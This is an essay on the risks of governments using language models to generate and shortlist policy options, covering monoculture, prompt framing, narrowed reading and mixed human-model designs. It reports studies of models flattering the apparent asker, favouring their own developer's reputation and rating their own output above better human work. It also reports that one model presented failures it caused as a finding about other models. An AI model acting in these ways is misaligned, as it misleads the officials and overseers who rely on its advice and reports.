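Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms hiring from the same pool of applicants and showed that they can make worse hires overall when they share a ranking algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgment. That result depends on the firms competing for applicants, since two firms cannot hire the same person. Governments don't compete for policies in this way because several can pass the same law, so the main danger for policy options is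 that institutions using the same model all miss the same ones.

There is fairly good evidence that models leave out the same ideas. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested leading models on questions with many valid answers and found that they often repeated a small, standard subset. *Argument Collapse* (2026) argues that models also narrow long-form public debate. In the strategy study, seven companies' models usually favoured the same side of a dilemma, so switching supplier may not help much. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models protects the range of available knowledge.

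The other possible losses are conjecture. Nobody has shown that several institutions overlooked the same policy because they used the same model, and this would be hard to show because an option no one proposed leaves no record. False agreement may be easier to detect. If five departments ask a chatbot similar questions and send a minister similar proposals, the minister may mistake them for five independent judgments.

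### Whoever writes the prompt sets the agenda

Anyone who convenes a panel influences what it discusses by choosing the members and writing the brief. Someone who generates options has a similar influence through the choice of model, prompt and personas. But panel members can complain that the question is badly framed or raise something the convener wanted to avoid, which a persona is unlikely to do unless the prompt invites it.

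Small tests by AlgorithmWatch show how much a prompt can change a model's conclusion. In one, a model drafted replies to two emails about AI regulation, both of which asked for an evidence-based answer, and had to pick the position that the evidence supported better. It sided with strong rules when replying to an email from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, that favoured them, and with caution when replying to one from the office of the centre-right Friedrich Merz that raised concerns about sweeping rules. Its confidence was medium both times.

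AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the politician addressed, but each email also stated the sender's own view, so the model may have agreed with whoever was writing. Similar changes had no effect in some other tests. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) uses a cleaner design that keeps the policy question and possible answers identical and changes only an opening line, which might introduce the user as a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank. The paper concludes that tests of a model's political bias partly measure how the model adapts to the person who seems to be asking.

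Officials, like language models, tell ministers what they want to hear, but a minister can at least seek out a human adviser known for disagreeing.

The problem is worse when the subject is AI, because the company that made the model has a stake in the answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for one form of this problem in a preregistered experiment. The researchers had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourable each response was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The researchers found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

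The estimated bias for xAI was 0.15, where 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the others. The most striking answers were about regulation. Given an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, DeepSeek's V4 Pro replied that the allegation alone was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and warned against "competitive panic". Finke and Casper picked that answer because it was unusually favourable even for that model. An official who read only one response would miss most of the bias.

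The study compares companies with one another, so it can't detect a bias that all their models share. Such a bias might matter most for AI policy, because every developer sells AI and would bear some of the cost of licensing, liability rules or a pause in development. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models treating AI as the default best choice in many fields, and tests for this in recommendations, salary estimates and estimates of how many degrees AI programmes award. It is conjecture that the same bias shapes policy advice.

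Little research directly tests how models advise governments on AI. Researchers could test this by giving a panel of people and models from several companies the same brief, such as how to limit the harm from AI companions, and counting how often each source proposed measures that would cost developers money. They would also need to vary the prompt, since an instruction to "support innovation" could affect the proposals more than the choice of model.

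### Narrower reading before the list begins

People who draft policy options first read about the problem, increasingly by asking a chatbot instead of searching the web. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects the range of claims they encounter. The University of Copenhagen publicised the work in September 2026 in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge*.

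The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as "write me an essay about...", on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each topic with the formula used earlier for ideas, and compared the models with the top 40 pages that Google returned for the topic.

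Before comparing sources, the researchers reduced the samples to equal coverage, so that each captured about the same share of what its source would eventually produce. Equal sample sizes would have favoured repetitive sources, because a few thousand claims may include everything a narrow source would produce but only a small part of what a wide one would.

| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
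|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | about 940 |
| Typical model, with web pages supplied | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 web pages | 3,110 |

Web search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and the true gap is probably larger because the web sample often had lower coverage than the models. (The university's announcement says GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the figure in that direction is about 16%.) Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English-language Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language. A ministry that asks in English about its own country's history may therefore get an account closer to the English Wikipedia's than to the local one.

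Idea diversity rose over three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, with especially large gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the gap with human crowds may now be smaller.

This is the best measured of the risks, but the evidence does not extend to policymaking. Few officials read 40 web pages or send 200 prompts, and Wright and colleagues did not compare one chatbot answer with the first few search results. Their score also counts every distinct claim, so false or irrelevant ones may account for some of the web's lead. Reading fewer claims could plausibly lead people to propose fewer options, but the study did not test this.

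### When a model also draws up the shortlist

When options are easy to generate, someone has to sort through many of them, and a model is the obvious tool. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

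If a model judges the ideas, even a modest preference for model-written ones could reduce the number of human ideas on a shortlist. Suppose 50 ideas from people and 50 from a model are equally good on average and vary equally in quality. If the judging model adds half a standard deviation to the score of every model-written idea, people will supply on average only about three of the top ten instead of five. An institution could therefore collect ideas from a varied crowd and still end up with a shortlist written mostly by the model.

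An earlier round of the same project points to another weakness in judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

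An idea's stated author can also distort a model's rating of it. AlgorithmWatch had a model rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, changing only the stated author. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to an economic institute at a Swiss university and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's response described the second attribution as implausible. Many people would instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it persuades its usual opponents.

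The self-preference finding comes from one organisation's research tasks, and applying it to policy shortlists is an extrapolation. Staff can guard against the effect with little effort by removing authors' names, having a model put all the ideas into one style, and letting people make the final selection. In a test of product ideas, rewriting the students' proposals in GPT-4's style barely changed how customers rated them, so people, at least, may not favour model prose for its style.

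### What a list of options cannot supply

Some of what people get from deliberation never appears in a list of options. A trade unionist may explain which version of a proposal would cause a strike, and an official may learn that a rule is impossible to enforce. By the end, participants understand why others object, even if they still disagree. The OECD notes that some people see empathy, mutual understanding and consensus-building as the main purpose of deliberative processes.

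A language model can draft a consensus statement from hundreds of contributions in minutes, but the OECD warns that such drafts may oversimplify the debate and settle on "central options" that hide the real disagreement. Participants who did not reach the compromise through their own debate may not know what each side gave up, or may not be willing to defend the compromise when it becomes unpopular.

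Some experimental evidence supports the loss of ownership. In the car-parts experiment, chatbot users felt less ownership of their ideas than people who worked alone, though the ideas were short and nobody had to carry them out. Staff plausibly put less effort into a strategy they did not help to write, but this experiment did not test that.

Legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends partly on what people think a government owes them. A better list of options is enough if good results make a decision acceptable, but even an excellent list can't replace participation if the people affected have a right to a say. The OECD takes the latter view, saying that governments should not treat simulated citizens as a substitute for their duty to involve real ones, though it allows narrow uses such as representing future generations.

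The argument is stronger for questions about the future of AI because disagreements about them are often about values. People can agree on the facts about griefbots and still disagree about whether a company should sell them to a grieving child. A list of options can't settle that disagreement, however varied it is, and those who lose have more reason to accept the result if they could propose their own option.

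### The realistic alternative is often worse than a good panel

These arguments mostly compare a model with a well-run panel, which few institutions can afford for every decision. Panels are also often small and narrow. In the AI-risk study, people neglected the environment just as the models did. The OECD also lists inaction as a risk, since a government without the money to process thousands of contributions may cancel a consultation that AI tools would have made possible.

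For many decisions, the alternative is one official with a deadline. Suppose an official working alone misses the good option 60% of the time, while the shared model misses it 30% of the time, as before. If the officials' misses are independent of each other's and of the model's, the ten institutions face these odds:

| How each institution gets its options | One institution misses the option | All ten miss it |
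|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 60% | 0.6% |
| The model alone | 30% | 30% |
| The official's list plus the model's | 18% | 0.2% |

Switching from officials to the model halves each institution's risk of failure but makes a collective failure 50 times more likely. Using both makes individual and collective failure less likely than using either alone. Each institution therefore has a good reason to adopt the model, but the public has a good reason to want officials to keep writing their own lists. The combination works only if officials write their lists before seeing the model's and their ideas reach the final list. It also works less well when officials and models share blind spots, which they probably do, since both learn from the same published material.

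Simulation can also prepare people for a real discussion. Before a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents study an issue and recommend a policy, a model could simulate the debate with a range of personas. The organisers could then look for arguments missing from their briefing papers, and trainee facilitators could practise stepping in when the simulated debate goes wrong. Training facilitators is a much easier task for the model than replacing the assembly, because trainees need a plausible disagreement, not an accurate forecast of what residents will say. In an emergency, when there is no time to convene anyone, simulated residents might also give a government a rough idea of likely objections.

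A simulated debate is still a poor guide to which arguments are missing. It will show the organisers an omission in their papers only if the model raises the missing argument, so they also need to ask residents what the papers have left out.

### Designs that keep people's input

Mixed designs differ mainly in which parts come from people. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, describes a small pilot in which nearly everything came from the model. The researchers described several virtual stakeholders in a prompt and had the model draft a strategy for reducing violent crime. The virtual stakeholders criticised the draft and suggested changes, the model kept those that improved overall satisfaction, and the cycle repeated. The final strategy was more detailed and better aligned with evidence than one the model wrote in a single step.

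RAND says such drafts are suited only to starting a discussion that people lead, and argues that they are a better start than a blank page. That holds if participants are free to abandon the draft. If they only amend it, the virtual stakeholders' output has already determined most of what the workshop will consider, and people's early ideas usually hold back their later ones.

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) have people do much more of the work. They study harms from generative AI in the media, specifically political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Laypeople read short scenarios set about five years in the future and proposed actions that particular groups could take, such as news publishers disclosing their use of AI. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, 31 actions remained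 against political manipulation, 16 against unemployment and 26 against sensationalism.

They then scored combinations of actions on three things:

- Laypeople rated each action's priority from 1 to 3 and their agreement with it from 1 to 7, and the researchers multiplied the two.
- The researchers themselves, who include specialists in policy, law and journalism, rated each action's cost from 1 to 3, or marked it as not viable.
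- A model rewrote the scenarios as if the actions were in force, and a model tuned to match laypeople's ratings estimated how much less severe and widespread the harm became.

The score for a set of actions is

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

where α, β and γ are weights that the policymaker chooses. With 31 possible actions there are 2^31 combinations, more than 2 billion, so the researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm. This method starts with some combinations, keeps the best, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats.

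The two kinds of human rating reveal different problems. Disclosure of AI use by news publishers scored 19.74 out of 21 for public support and had the lowest cost rating. Government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news also had fairly strong support, with an average agreement of 5.8 out of 7. But the panel rated it 4, meaning not viable, and the researchers note that punishing fake news would conflict with freedom of speech and the press.

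The choice of actions depends heavily on the weights given to harm reduction, cost and support. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, set A reduces harm by 0.8, costs 0.6 and has support of 0.7, while set B reduces harm by 0.4, costs 0.1 and has support of 0.9. If cost is subtracted and each weight is one third, B wins by 0.40 to 0.30. With weights of 0.8 for harm and 0.1 for each of the others, A wins by 0.65 to 0.40. In the researchers' runs, equal weights led to only a few cheap, popular actions, while prioritizing harm reduction led to many varied ones.

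This shows a value judgment that a model's plain list would hide, since anyone can see the weights and argue for different ones. The method also returns several good combinations, which Barnett and colleagues suggest as a starting point for deliberation. They stress that the harm score reflects what laypeople would perceive, not a law's real effect.

The study's weak point is that GPT-4 wrote the scenarios that the laypeople read, so its output partly determined which futures they were asked to prevent. Someone who loses a job in a way the scenarios didn't cover has no obvious place to say so. The researchers could fix this by having some participants write their own scenarios first. They could then check whether those participants propose actions that nobody in the other group thought of.

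None of these designs protects against ten institutions running the same procedure with the same model. AlgorithmWatch points out that reviewing one official's output cannot reveal that many officials are converging, so someone has to compare chatbot use across people. The same is true of institutions. Departments could publish the prompts and raw lists behind a strategy, along with the options people contributed, so that an auditor could count how many of the options were different.
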